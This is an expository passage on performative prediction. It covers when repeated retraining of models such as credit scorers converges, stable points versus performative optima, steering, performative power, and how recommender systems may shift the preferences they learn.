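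An institution that retrains its model also needs some data that its predictions have not affected. Police could send a fraction of patrols to districts chosen at random and estimate crime rates from those patrols alone. With the numbers in the urn example, they would need about 15,000 random patrols in each district to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 11% and 10%. But 1,000 in each would usually be enough to show that the rates differ by no more than a few points, which is too little to justify sending every patrol to one district.

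Withholding a prediction is hard to justify if acting on it would lead to a treatment that trials have shown to help that kind of patient, but easier if nobody knows whether acting on it does more good than harm. Hospitals can also use models that predict a patient's outcome both with and without treatment. These require large randomized trials of the treatment, or records that include every important reason doctors treated some patients and not others. In the radiotherapy example, such a model could have shown that the patients with the worst forecasts had the most to gain.

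## When repeated retraining settles (2020)

In the radiotherapy example, the hospital's retrained model forecasts correctly, and retraining it on new data doesn't change it further. Other institutions never reach that point because people adapt to each new model and make it wrong again. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which repeated retraining settles on a single model, whatever model it starts from. The condition depends on how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, relative to how sharply the loss rises away from the best model.

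### The distribution map

The 1954 theorem used a response function, which gives one outcome for each published forecast. A predictive model makes a separate forecast for each person, and people may change their features as well as their outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replaced the response function with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. For a lender, D(θ) would describe the applicants under scoring rule θ, including any credit lines they opened because of the rule and whether they repaid.

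A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

Here z is one case, with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ affects this average by changing both the predictions and the cases. The model with the lowest performative risk is the performative optimum, which usually differs from the model that retraining settles on.

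Retraining ignores the effect on the cases. It takes the data produced under the current model θ_t as given and fits the next model to them:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss over cases from D(θ_t)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. An institution can check for stability without knowing D, by collecting data under its current model and testing whether a newly fitted model does any better on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to replace it, even if another model would have a lower loss once deployed. A stable model can also be inaccurate, because it only has to fit its own data better than any other model of the same type, such as any other linear formula.

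The distribution map depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model in January and in December produces the same data, whatever the institution did in between. This is a simplification, since a borrower who opened three credit lines to satisfy last year's rule may still have them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work in which the population also responds to earlier models. Retraining can also converge in that setting, under a modified condition.

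### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. The coin can stand for a loan, with heads meaning that the borrower repays. A feature X is 1 for borrowers with strong credit files and −1 for those with weak ones. The model forecasts a repayment chance of 0.5 + θX, and the actual chance is:

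0.5 + μX + εθX

The number μ is the effect of the file itself, and ε is the effect of the forecast, for example because borrowers with better forecasts pay lower interest.

Let both be 0.2. Before the bank uses a model, 70% of borrowers with strong files repay and 30% of those with weak files do, so the best fit is θ = 0.20. Deploying that model raises repayment in the strong group to 74% and lowers it in the weak group to 26%. The bank then retrains on the new data.

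| Deployed θ | Forecast for strong files | Share who repay | θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.248 |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.2496 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.25 |

Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ, where the slope ε is 0.2, so the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The distance from it starts at 0.05 and shrinks to 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0004 over the next three rounds. The pollster who kept publishing updated forecasts followed the same procedure. If ε were −0.2, so that a favorable forecast made people less likely to repay, the models would go from 0.20 to 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664, alternating above and below a stable point of about 0.167 as they approached it.

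### Measuring how far a population moves

A slope is enough to describe the coin, but a population with many features needs a measure of the distance between two distributions. Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth that is higher where cases are more common. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. If every applicant raises one feature by 0.5, the whole pile moves by 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. If defaults rise from 20% to 26% and nothing else changes, 6% of the pile moves from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.06.

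A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

W is the Wasserstein distance, and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. A population that ignores the model has a sensitivity of 0. In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 changes each group's repayment rate by two percentage points, so the distributions are 0.02 apart and the sensitivity is 0.2.

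Some populations have no finite sensitivity. If many students have the same forecast and a school helps everyone below a cutoff, an arbitrarily small change in the model's parameters θ can move all of them across the cutoff and cause a sudden shift in the data.

### The theorem

The theorem also requires the loss to be γ-strongly convex and β-smooth. A loss is γ-strongly convex if, as the parameters change, it curves upward at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ² in every direction. When γ is large, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. A loss is β-smooth if moving a case by one unit changes the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters by at most β. The original version also limits how fast this slope changes with the parameters, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove the theorem without this limit.

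**Theorem.** If the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and the sensitivity ε is less than γ/β, then repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

In the coin example, the loss is the squared error and both γ and β are 2, so the factor is 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.2, the rate at which the distance shrank. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds are enough to shrink the distance to less than 1% of its original size. With a factor of 0.9, this could take 44 rounds, or almost four years for a bank that retrains every month.

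This proof sketch starts with two models a distance d apart. Deploying one instead of the other moves the population by at most εd. Retraining on the two resulting populations returns models A and B, which are a distance r apart.

1. B is the best model for the second population, so the average loss there has a slope of zero at B.
2. The first population is at most εd away, so the slope at B on that population is at most βεd.
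3. On the first population the best model is A. Because the loss is strongly convex, the slope at a distance r from A is at least γr.
4. Therefore γr ≤ βεd, which means that r is at most (εβ/γ) × d.

The population's response moves the two retrained models apart, and the curvature of the loss limits how far. When ε is below γ/β, the curvature has the stronger effect, and each round brings any two models closer. The proof then follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, by which a rule that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the rule leads there from any start. Brouwer's theorem, which the 1954 papers used, shows only that at least one fixed point exists.

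### Why each condition matters

For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues built an example where retraining fails to converge if that condition is dropped. In every example, the outcome is a single number y that depends only on the deployed model.

Convexity without a minimum amount of curvature does not guarantee that retraining settles. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ, with ε positive. If the deployed θ is 1, then y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and retraining returns to 1. The models alternate forever, even if ε is only 0.001. There is a stable point at 0, but retraining reaches it only by starting there.

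A loss that is not smooth can have a similar effect. Suppose again that y = εθ, with ε = 0.1, and that the loss is C × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², where C is very large. The first term has a kink at yθ = −1. Starting from θ = 2, the outcome is 0.2, and the first term is lowest when θ is −5 or less. Within that range, the second term is smallest at −5, the value closest to 1, so retraining moves θ to −5. The outcome is then −0.5, the first term is lowest when θ is at least 2, and retraining moves θ back to 2. A weaker response (a smaller ε) widens the swing, because the lower value is −1/(2ε).

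Retraining can also fail because the population is too sensitive. With a squared loss and y = 1 + εθ, each round replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0:

- If ε = 0.5, the models are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching a stable point at 2.
- If ε = 1, they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there is no stable point.
- If ε = 2, they are 1, 3, 7 and so on, moving away from the stable point at −1.

In the last example, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the prediction θ reaches ½. The loss is again the squared error. A prediction of 1 leads to an outcome of 0, so the retrained model predicts 0. That leads to an outcome of 1, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. A school that helps only students with poor forecasts could produce a cycle like this if the students it helped always passed and the others always failed.

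These examples show that convergence is not guaranteed for every problem if any one of the conditions is dropped, but retraining may still converge when one fails. In the urn model of policing, patrols that follow the previous month's records settle almost entirely in district A, even though the model does not meet the condition everywhere. When nearly all patrols are in B, each extra percentage point of patrols in A produces about 1.1 points of new records in A, a slope above 1. As a result, the model has two stable points, with all patrols in A or all in B, and neither matches the crime rates.

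A stable point can exist but be hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within fixed limits. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, report a recent proof that finding a stable point is "PPAD-hard" when εβ/γ is above 1. A fast general method for finding one would therefore also solve a large class of other fixed-point problems for which no fast method is known.

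An institution can make retraining settle by adding a penalty on large parameters, which increases γ. In the example with y = 1 + 2θ, adding 3θ² to the squared loss raises γ from 2 to 8 and lowers the factor from 2 to 0.5. Starting from 0, the models are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and they approach 0.5. But when the model predicts 0.5, the outcome is 2, so the model is stable but badly wrong.

### Limited data

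The theorem assumes that the institution sees the whole population in each round. Perdomo and colleagues also analysed retraining on samples, which brings the model close to the stable point if ε is less than γ/(2β), half the original limit. Their bound on the number of cases needed grows very quickly with the number of features. Halving the allowed distance from the stable point roughly doubles the bound once for each feature and once more for the outcome, so with ten features it rises by a factor of about 2,048.

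Later methods need far less data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one that adjusts the model slightly after each case and redeploys it immediately. It converges to the stable point whenever ε is below γ/β, and collecting ten times as many cases eventually reduces the bound on the average squared distance from that point about tenfold. If each deployment is expensive, an institution can instead collect more cases between deployments. This takes fewer deployments but more data in total, and it works better when the population responds strongly.

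### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. They used 18,357 records, about 45% of them defaults, with ten features for each borrower. Simulated applicants could manipulate three of these features: the share of their available credit they were using and their numbers of open credit lines and real estate loans. The lender predicted default with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

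Applicants wanted a low predicted risk, but changing a feature had a cost that rose with the square of the change. Their best response was to change each feature by ε times its coefficient. Hennessy and Goodhart's applicants respond the same way, with ε equal to one divided by the cost parameter. The simulation applied each new rule's shift to the original records. Manipulation never affected whether a borrower defaulted, so the simulation covered only gaming.

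Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, the models swung back and forth at a high ε. Replacing full retraining with one small adjustment per round gave similar results but slower convergence.

Of the ε values tested, only 0.01 met the theorem's condition for full retraining, and none met the stricter condition proved for small adjustments. Both methods still converged for small values of ε, so the conditions are stricter than this simulation required.

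The guarantee covered only very weak responses. The penalty on large coefficients gave a γ of about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the limit on ε was below 0.03. The researchers had scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 0.01 a coefficient of 1 would lead applicants to change a feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

This limit is low partly because the theorem requires curvature for every case. The lender can learn little about most combinations of coefficients from one borrower's record, so only the penalty guarantees curvature in those directions. Averaging over thousands of different borrowers usually adds more curvature. Lee and Zrnic show that their version of the result needs only the average loss to be strongly convex, which can allow a larger γ and a higher limit.

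The simulation used real borrower records but calculated the borrowers' responses with a formula. Unlike the Kenyan phone experiment, it did not measure how much real people change their behaviour when a coefficient changes, so it can't show whether a real lender's retraining would settle.

### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem does not apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by working with predictions instead of parameters. A squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, however complicated the network is. People also usually respond to what a model predicts about them, and two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions.

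This requires a stricter measure of how far the population moves, the chi-squared divergence. It compares how common each kind of case is under two models, and it is infinite if a case that occurs under one never occurs under the other. The applicants in Perdomo and colleagues' simulation would not meet this condition, because each rule moves their features to slightly different values. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance would not be enough. In their counterexample, the model multiplies one feature by a number that retraining switches between 1.5/ε and 2.5/ε forever, however low the sensitivity ε is.

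For neural networks, the proof shows only that retraining converges to the neighbourhood of a stable model. The neighbourhood is smaller if the network can closely approximate the best possible predictions.

They tested this on the Kaggle credit data with a small two-layer network. In their simulation, each rejected applicant replaces their manipulable features with those of another applicant chosen at random. The chance of rejection is the predicted risk plus a constant δ. The theory guarantees convergence if δ is above about 0.67, and the results at 0.7 and 0.9 were consistent with it. But at δ = 0.7, at least 70% of applicants change their features whatever the model predicts, and at δ = 0.9 at least 90% do. The model's predictions can affect only the remaining share, so performativity is weak in both cases.

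### Populations that also change for other reasons

The original theorem assumes that the data change only because of the model. Lee and Zrnic add change from outside, using the mixture in which a share α_t of the data at time t does not depend on the model. If this share never falls below α, the condition becomes:

ε < γ / ((1 − α)β)

If at least half of the data is unaffected by the model, retraining can therefore settle at twice the sensitivity. In the coin example, if the forecast affected only half of the borrowers, each round would replace θ with 0.2 + 0.1θ. The stable point would be about 0.222, and the distance to it would shrink to a tenth each round instead of a fifth.

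Outside change also moves the stable point, so retraining has to follow it. Suppose each round halves the distance to the current stable point, which then moves by 0.1. The distance settles at 0.2 or less, because halving 0.2 leaves 0.1 and the move adds at most 0.1 back. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss, compared with deploying the stable model in every round, is at most proportional to the starting distance plus the total distance the stable point moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well if outside conditions change slowly, but may work badly if they change quickly and unpredictably.

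### Choosing among past models at random

Farina and Perdomo remove the limit on sensitivity, and their result covers even discontinuous responses. They look for a stable mixture of models rather than a single stable model. The institution keeps the models from every round and picks one at random each time it makes predictions. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

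The result applies to any online learning method (one that updates its model as each new case arrives) whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. After T rounds, the mixture is stable on average up to an error of regret/T. The proof uses the fact that these methods have low regret even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing the model, and a population that responds to the model cannot cause more regret than the worst such opponent.

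Farina and Perdomo show that retraining has this property if the loss is strongly convex and each new model uses all past data instead of only the latest. After T rounds, the error is then at most a constant times (log T + 1)/T. This fraction is about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

In the example that cycled between 1 and 0, retraining on all past data with a squared loss means predicting the average of the outcomes so far. The predictions are then 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and 3/7, and they continue to approach ½. The outcomes still switch between 0 and 1, because the population jumps at ½. But about half of them are 1, so no fixed prediction does much better than ½ on the accumulated data.

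This makes stability possible in places like Wisconsin, where schools acted on cutoffs. But this stability is weaker, because it applies only to the average over all the models. A school district that looked only at the data from its latest model could still find a better model and want to switch. Stable predictions can also be uninformative. In the example, the average squared error approaches 0.25, the same as predicting 50% every time.

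## Lowering error by changing the population (2021 to 2026)

In the coin example, repeated retraining leads to a stable model that forecasts a 75% chance of repayment for borrowers with strong credit files and 25% for those with weak ones. These forecasts exactly match the actual repayment rates, but the bank could lower its average loss by publishing inaccurate forecasts.

With μ and ε both at 0.2, the bank's performative risk is:

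PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

This is lowest at θ = 0.4/1.2, or about 0.333, which is the performative optimum. The table splits each model's loss into two parts. The first is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of a group that repays. This is the average squared error that remains even with a perfect forecast for the group. The second is the square of the gap between the forecast and *p*.

| Model | Forecast for strong files | Share who repay | Loss with a perfect forecast | Loss from the wrong forecast | Total |
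|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit, θ = 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable point, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimum, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

At the optimum, the bank's forecast for strong files is almost seven points too high. This mistake adds 0.0044 to the bank's error, but the exaggerated forecasts also push repayment rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Borrowers with weak files are worse off. The bank forecasts that 16.7% of them will repay, and their actual repayment rate is 23.3%, down from 25% at the stable point and 30% before the bank used a model.

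If favourable forecasts made people less likely to repay (ε = −0.2), the optimum would be about 0.143 and the stable point about 0.167. The bank would then do best with forecasts slightly too close to 50%, because more confident forecasts would make outcomes less predictable.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of reducing performative risk. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of θ on data from the distribution D. Then:

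PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on the current population, and lowering it is learning in the usual sense. Steering lowers the loss through the term in brackets, which is the change in loss when the population responds to the new model.

Suppose the bank moves from the stable point to the optimum. On the current borrowers, the new model's loss is 0.1944, which is 0.0069 higher than the old model's. After deployment, the borrowers' response reduces the loss by 0.0111, leaving it 0.0042 lower than before the move. A bank that only retrains will never make this move, because the new model looks worse on all the data it has.

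### When retraining finds the worst model

The coin's stable point is only slightly worse than its optimum, but the difference can be much larger. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk of all. The outcome is *z* = εθ, and the loss is −βθ*z* + (γ/2)θ². Substituting the outcome into the loss gives:

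PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Let β and γ both be 1, let ε be 0.75, and keep θ between −10 and 10. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², so the best models are 10 and −10 and the worst is 0. If the institution starts at 10, the outcome is 7.5, and the best fit to that outcome is θ = 7.5. On the current data, switching to 7.5 appears to lower the loss from −25 to about −28.1. But after the institution deploys the new model, the outcome falls to 5.625 and the loss rises to about −14.1. Each later round also appears to lower the loss but actually raises it, as the model approaches 0.

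Retraining converges here because ε is below γ/β, the threshold in the 2020 convergence theorem. That theorem guarantees a stable point but does not establish how good that point is. An earlier result by Perdomo and colleagues bounds the distance between stable points and optima, but in this example the bound is too loose to rule out any model.

An institution can search for the optimum more easily if the performative risk is convex, meaning that its graph is shaped like a bowl and every path downhill leads to the lowest point. A convex loss is not enough to ensure this, because the population changes too. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex under four conditions:

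- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters.
- The loss is β-smooth in the data.
- The sensitivity ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining.
- The distribution map satisfies "mixture dominance". For any fixed model, the average loss on the population that a halfway point between two deployed models would produce is no higher than on an equal mix of the two models' populations. The same holds for every other point between the two.

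The coin satisfies mixture dominance because the chance of repayment changes linearly with θ. Its limit on ε is exactly 0.5, because the coefficient of θ² in its performative risk is 1 − 2ε, which is negative for any larger ε.

For some kinds of response, the risk stays convex however strong the response is. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the average outcome is always μ, but its standard deviation is ε times the prediction θ. The stable prediction is μ and the optimum is μ/(1 + ε²). With μ = 10 and ε = 1, the optimal prediction is 5, although the outcome still averages 10. Predicting 5 instead of 10 halves the standard deviation of the outcome, which lowers the expected squared error from 100 to 50.

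### Ways to find the optimum

An institution can show that its current model is stable using only data from that model. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to show the model is optimal, the institution would have to compare it with every other possible model, each on the population that it would produce. It can't deploy them all, so it needs some other information about how people respond.

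One approach, Miller and colleagues' two-stage method, first estimates how the population responds, assuming that the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters. The institution deploys a series of randomly chosen models and measures how the data move with the parameters, then deploys a model with all its parameters at zero to see the population without any shift. It can then simulate the response to any model and choose the best one. In the coin example, two deployments would be enough if the groups were large. Repayment among borrowers with strong files is 70% at θ = 0 and 74% at θ = 0.2, so the slope is 0.2, and the institution can calculate the whole risk curve from it.

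A second approach follows the slope of the performative risk, which has a part due to learning and a part due to steering. At the coin's stable point the learning part is zero, so retraining stops, but the steering part is −0.1, so the bank could still lower its loss by raising θ. Computing the steering part requires either a formula for how likely each kind of case is under each model, or a rule for how each person's data change with the model. An institution that has neither can deploy models with small random changes and see which have a lower loss. This "derivative-free" search needs no model of the response, but if the risk is not convex it may stop at a point that is better than nearby points but not the best overall.

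The derivative-free search also needs much more data than the two-stage method. If the number of parameters doubles and the allowed excess loss halves, the two-stage method needs about four times as many cases and the derivative-free search about 16 times as many. In Miller and colleagues' tests on the simulated lender from the 2020 paper, a few thousand cases were enough for the two-stage method, while the derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. When the response was very strong (ε = 100), the two-stage method lost little accuracy, but the derivative-free search never became useful, even after extensive tuning.

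This comparison favours the two-stage method because the simulated applicants respond linearly, exactly as it assumes. Miller and colleagues also report that, at ε = 0.0001, both methods were clearly more accurate than retraining, and they take this as evidence that stable points perform badly. At that strength, an applicant changes a feature by only 0.0001 times the feature's coefficient, so much of the difference may come from how quickly each method fits the data.

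Bandit methods don't require a convex risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses all the data from each deployment. The bank can calculate any other model's loss on its current borrowers, and the sensitivity limits how much their response could change that loss. Suppose the bank has deployed the stable model and is considering a forecast of 50% for everyone. On the current borrowers, this forecast has a loss of 0.25. The response could lower the loss by at most 0.05, to 0.20, which is still worse than the stable model's 0.1875, so the bank can reject the forecast without deploying it.

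To do this, the bank has to know a limit on the sensitivity, and the search can be very slow. With eight parameters, halving the guaranteed limit on the average excess loss can take about 1,000 times as many deployments. Each deployment makes forecasts for real people, and some of those forecasts are bad. An estimated response model needs far less data, but collecting more data does not correct errors in the model's assumed form.

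### Changing a population and learning from it

These methods also assume that what an institution learns from one group applies to others. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how far this assumption fails when people respond to predictions. In their main example, an employment agency predicts which job seekers will stay unemployed for a long time and offers training to those at highest risk. The agency tests its model in some job centres and then wants to use it across Germany.

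Rodemann and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much worse the model could do on the whole population than on the sample. One part of the bound shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with *m*/*n*, the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions, and collecting more data does not reduce it unless this share also falls. If people respond strongly, the bound can grow exponentially with the number of times the model is retrained on the changed sample. They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it.

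They illustrate the bound with German labour market records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (about 3%). With 95% confidence, the model's loss in the population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.30, of which 0.29 comes from these changes and 0.01 from the limited sample. An allowance of 0.30 is large, because a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a logistic loss of 0.69.

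The agency's records do not include predictions, so nobody knows how many of the 1,816 changes were responses to a prediction. In a second illustration, the researchers simulated training for the 1 to 50% of people at highest risk and assumed that it always led to a job. The bound rose as more people received training. A higher bound is a weaker guarantee, but the error itself may not be higher, because the bound covers the worst case, in which responses to the predictions make them come true in the sample but false in the wider population.

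Rodemann and colleagues advise keeping the model that was fitted before anyone responded, because it has the tightest guarantee, and using the later samples to estimate how many people respond. An institution can learn a lot from changes it makes deliberately and records, as in the two-stage method. The trade-off is worst when people change in ways the institution does not understand.

### Telling performative change from other change

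An institution that sees its data drift first has to find out whether its model is the cause. The detector in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* does this with an experiment on a stream of cases:

1. It divides the cases into groups by the value of a feature and gives each group a fixed prediction, in a pattern like a checkerboard, whatever the real model would predict.
2. After a set number of cases, it swaps the groups' predictions, and it keeps swapping them at regular intervals.
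3. For each interval, it compares how common each group was at the start and at the end.
4. It tests whether groups grew or shrank more under one prediction than under the other.

For example, messages of a certain kind might become more common whenever a spam filter lets them through. If this effect is performative, it should change when one filter is swapped for another, while an outside trend would continue regardless.

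The researchers tested the detector mainly on artificial streams of 100,000 cases. It often missed weak effects when the intervals were short, but longer intervals made it more sensitive. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no performative effect, although the researchers had set their test's significance level at 1%. The method also requires some deliberately arbitrary predictions, which are acceptable in a spam filter but usually not in a hospital that gives or withholds treatment on the basis of a prediction.

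Past data can sometimes reveal a forecast's effect on outcomes without a new experiment. In 2022, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang proposed "predicting from predictions", which treats the old forecast as one more feature when predicting the outcome. This works only if the institution recorded the forecasts and they varied in ways that the other features don't fully explain.

Suppose the bank has used only the model with θ = 0.20. Every borrower with a strong file got a forecast of 70%, and 74% of them repaid. The bank can't tell from these records whether the forecast contributed to the 74%. But if it had randomly raised half of the forecasts to 75% and lowered the others to 65%, repayment would have been 75% in the first group and 73% in the second. Dividing the two-point difference in repayment by the ten-point difference in forecasts gives an effect of 0.2. The bank would need about 7,500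 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in repayment.

The effect of forecasts is most clearly identifiable when the forecasts are randomized. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, it can also be identifiable if the forecasts take only a few values, like Wisconsin's risk labels, or if the forecasting formula is complex enough relative to the true relation between features and outcomes. The guarantees fail for a smooth formula with no randomness, which many ordinary scoring models use. With such a formula, the bank's records would fit several different accounts of its influence equally well.

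### How much a firm can steer

Traffic forecasts have a larger effect when millions of drivers use the same service than when several services share them. In 2022 Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed measuring this influence as *performative power*:

P = the largest value, over all actions *f* open to the firm, of the average over users *u* of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

Here z(u) is a user's data under current conditions, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference. Suppose the bank is at its stable point and can publish any forecast from 0 to 100%, and let z(u) be a borrower's chance of repaying. The bank would change repayment most by reversing its judgements, forecasting 0% for strong files and 100% for weak ones. Repayment would then fall from 75% to 60% in the strong group and rise from 25% to 40% in the weak group. The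 bank's performative power is therefore 15 percentage points, whether or not it would want to make this change.

Performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering the population. A firm without this power can lower its error only by learning to predict the population as it is. In a simple market model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalized predictions increase it. Two firms offering identical services have none. Real services are rarely identical, and switching takes effort, so competition between two firms would not usually be enough to eliminate performative power.

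Nobody can test every action a firm might take, but the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on the firm's power. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on online search, using a browser extension to measure how a result's position affects clicks. An extension can change what participants see on their own screens, so researchers don't need the search company's cooperation.

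Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that consistently moving the first result down could distort its traffic by as much as 66%. They apply this figure to the Google Shopping case, in which European courts considered whether Google had unfairly favoured its own price-comparison service. If 80% of a rival site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results, Google could influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. They include the second 0.8 to allow for a smaller effect on the second result.

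The 66% comes from an experiment, and the European Commission's case file supports a figure close to 80% for Google's share, but the other two numbers are assumptions. If only 35% of visitors arrived when the site was near the top, the result would be 15%. The calculation also assumes that one user's clicks don't affect what others do. This is reasonable over a short period but may not hold over a longer one if the search engine learns its rankings from clicks.

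Users can also steer a firm by coordinating. Hardt and colleagues (2023) consider a group that adds the same rare signal to its data, such as a hidden watermark in videos, and pairs the signal with the label the group wants the firm's model to learn. If the group makes up 1% of the training data and the signal would otherwise occur in 0.1% of cases, the model will give the desired label to at least 90% of cases with the signal. This result assumes that the firm fits its data perfectly and does not look for such signals.

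### Whether a lower error is the right aim

Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimum usually more desirable than a stable point because it has the lowest loss. But this loss is the institution's, and the people it steers may be worse off. Miller and colleagues describe a self-fulfilling case in which the average outcome always equals the prediction, and outcomes vary more when the prediction is higher. Every model is then stable, and the optimum is to predict zero for everyone. If the outcomes were exam marks, a school would be most accurate if it convinced all its students that they would get zero, which would bring their average mark down to zero.

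Rules designed to account for gaming can also burden the people they judge. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021) studied the standard model of strategic classification, which assumes that every applicant responds perfectly rationally. They found that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, this one leads to optimal rules that impose the highest social burden. When they allowed for some noise in people's responses, the optimal rules were less demanding.

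An institution at a performative optimum may also have a reason to disclose one model and use another, as the deceptive lender described earlier did. At its optimum, the bank publishes a forecast of 83.3% but expects 76.7% of strong files to repay, so it would gain by privately using 76.7%. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, such deception always benefits the institution if the performative optimum is not stable.

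An institution that seeks a stable point avoids this temptation, and it can find one without knowing how people respond. But a stable point can preserve a bad situation, as at the hospital that withheld radiotherapy from the patients with the most to gain from it. Steering could help those patients if the hospital aimed for their survival as well as accurate forecasts.

Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for undesirable outcomes to the loss. Suppose the bank's two groups are equally large, and the bank adds a penalty of 2 for each default by a borrower with a weak file. The optimum then falls from 0.333 to 0.167. The bank forecasts that 33.3% of the weak group will repay, and 26.7% do, compared with 23.3% at the original optimum. Repayment in the strong group falls from 76.7% to 73.3%, so the total number of defaults stays the same, and the bank has to decide which group's defaults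 matter more. Retraining would still settle at 0.25 whatever the size of the penalty, because refitting treats the borrowers' outcomes as fixed and the penalty depends only on those outcomes.

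## Recommender systems that shift the preferences they learn (2022 to 2026)

The bank in the coin example could make repayment more predictable by publishing exaggerated forecasts. A recommender system, which chooses the videos, posts or articles that a site shows each user, might similarly make people's tastes more predictable. The site trains the system on users' clicks on the items it shows. If seeing an item makes a user like similar items more, later clicks partly reflect what the system showed before, and training on them leads it to show more items of that kind.

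### Three explanations for the same clicks

Clicks alone rarely reveal whether anyone's taste has changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a standard model of choice, in which the chance that a user picks an item x from a menu is proportional to:

m(x) × exp(β × x·u)

Here m(x) is item x's share of the menu, and x·u is the item's value to a user with preferences u. The number β measures how consistently the user picks the items they value most.

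Suppose that half of a reader's menu is politics and half is sport, she likes both equally, and half of her clicks go to politics. A year later, 80% do. There are three possible reasons:

- **A narrower menu.** Politics now fills 80% of the menu, and she still likes both subjects equally.
- **A changed preference.** The menu is still half politics, but a political article now has four times the weight of a sports article for her.
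- **Better matching.** The menu is still half politics and her tastes are the same, but the site has learned that she cares about local politics and has replaced the national stories with local ones. She would have given these four times the weight from the start.

A site could test whether a user's preferences have changed by showing her the same randomly chosen menu at the beginning and end of the year, since only a changed preference would change her choices. To tell whether its feed caused the change, the site would also need a comparison group with a different feed, because an election could make everyone more interested in politics. When a site pools all its users' clicks, the average can also change because people with other tastes have left.

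Some studies of real feeds measure only what the system shows people. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the system amplified messages from far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left participants who followed them. With only 51 such participants, the 95% confidence interval was 5% to 43%. This is evidence that the system narrowed what these participants saw, but it does not show that their views changed.

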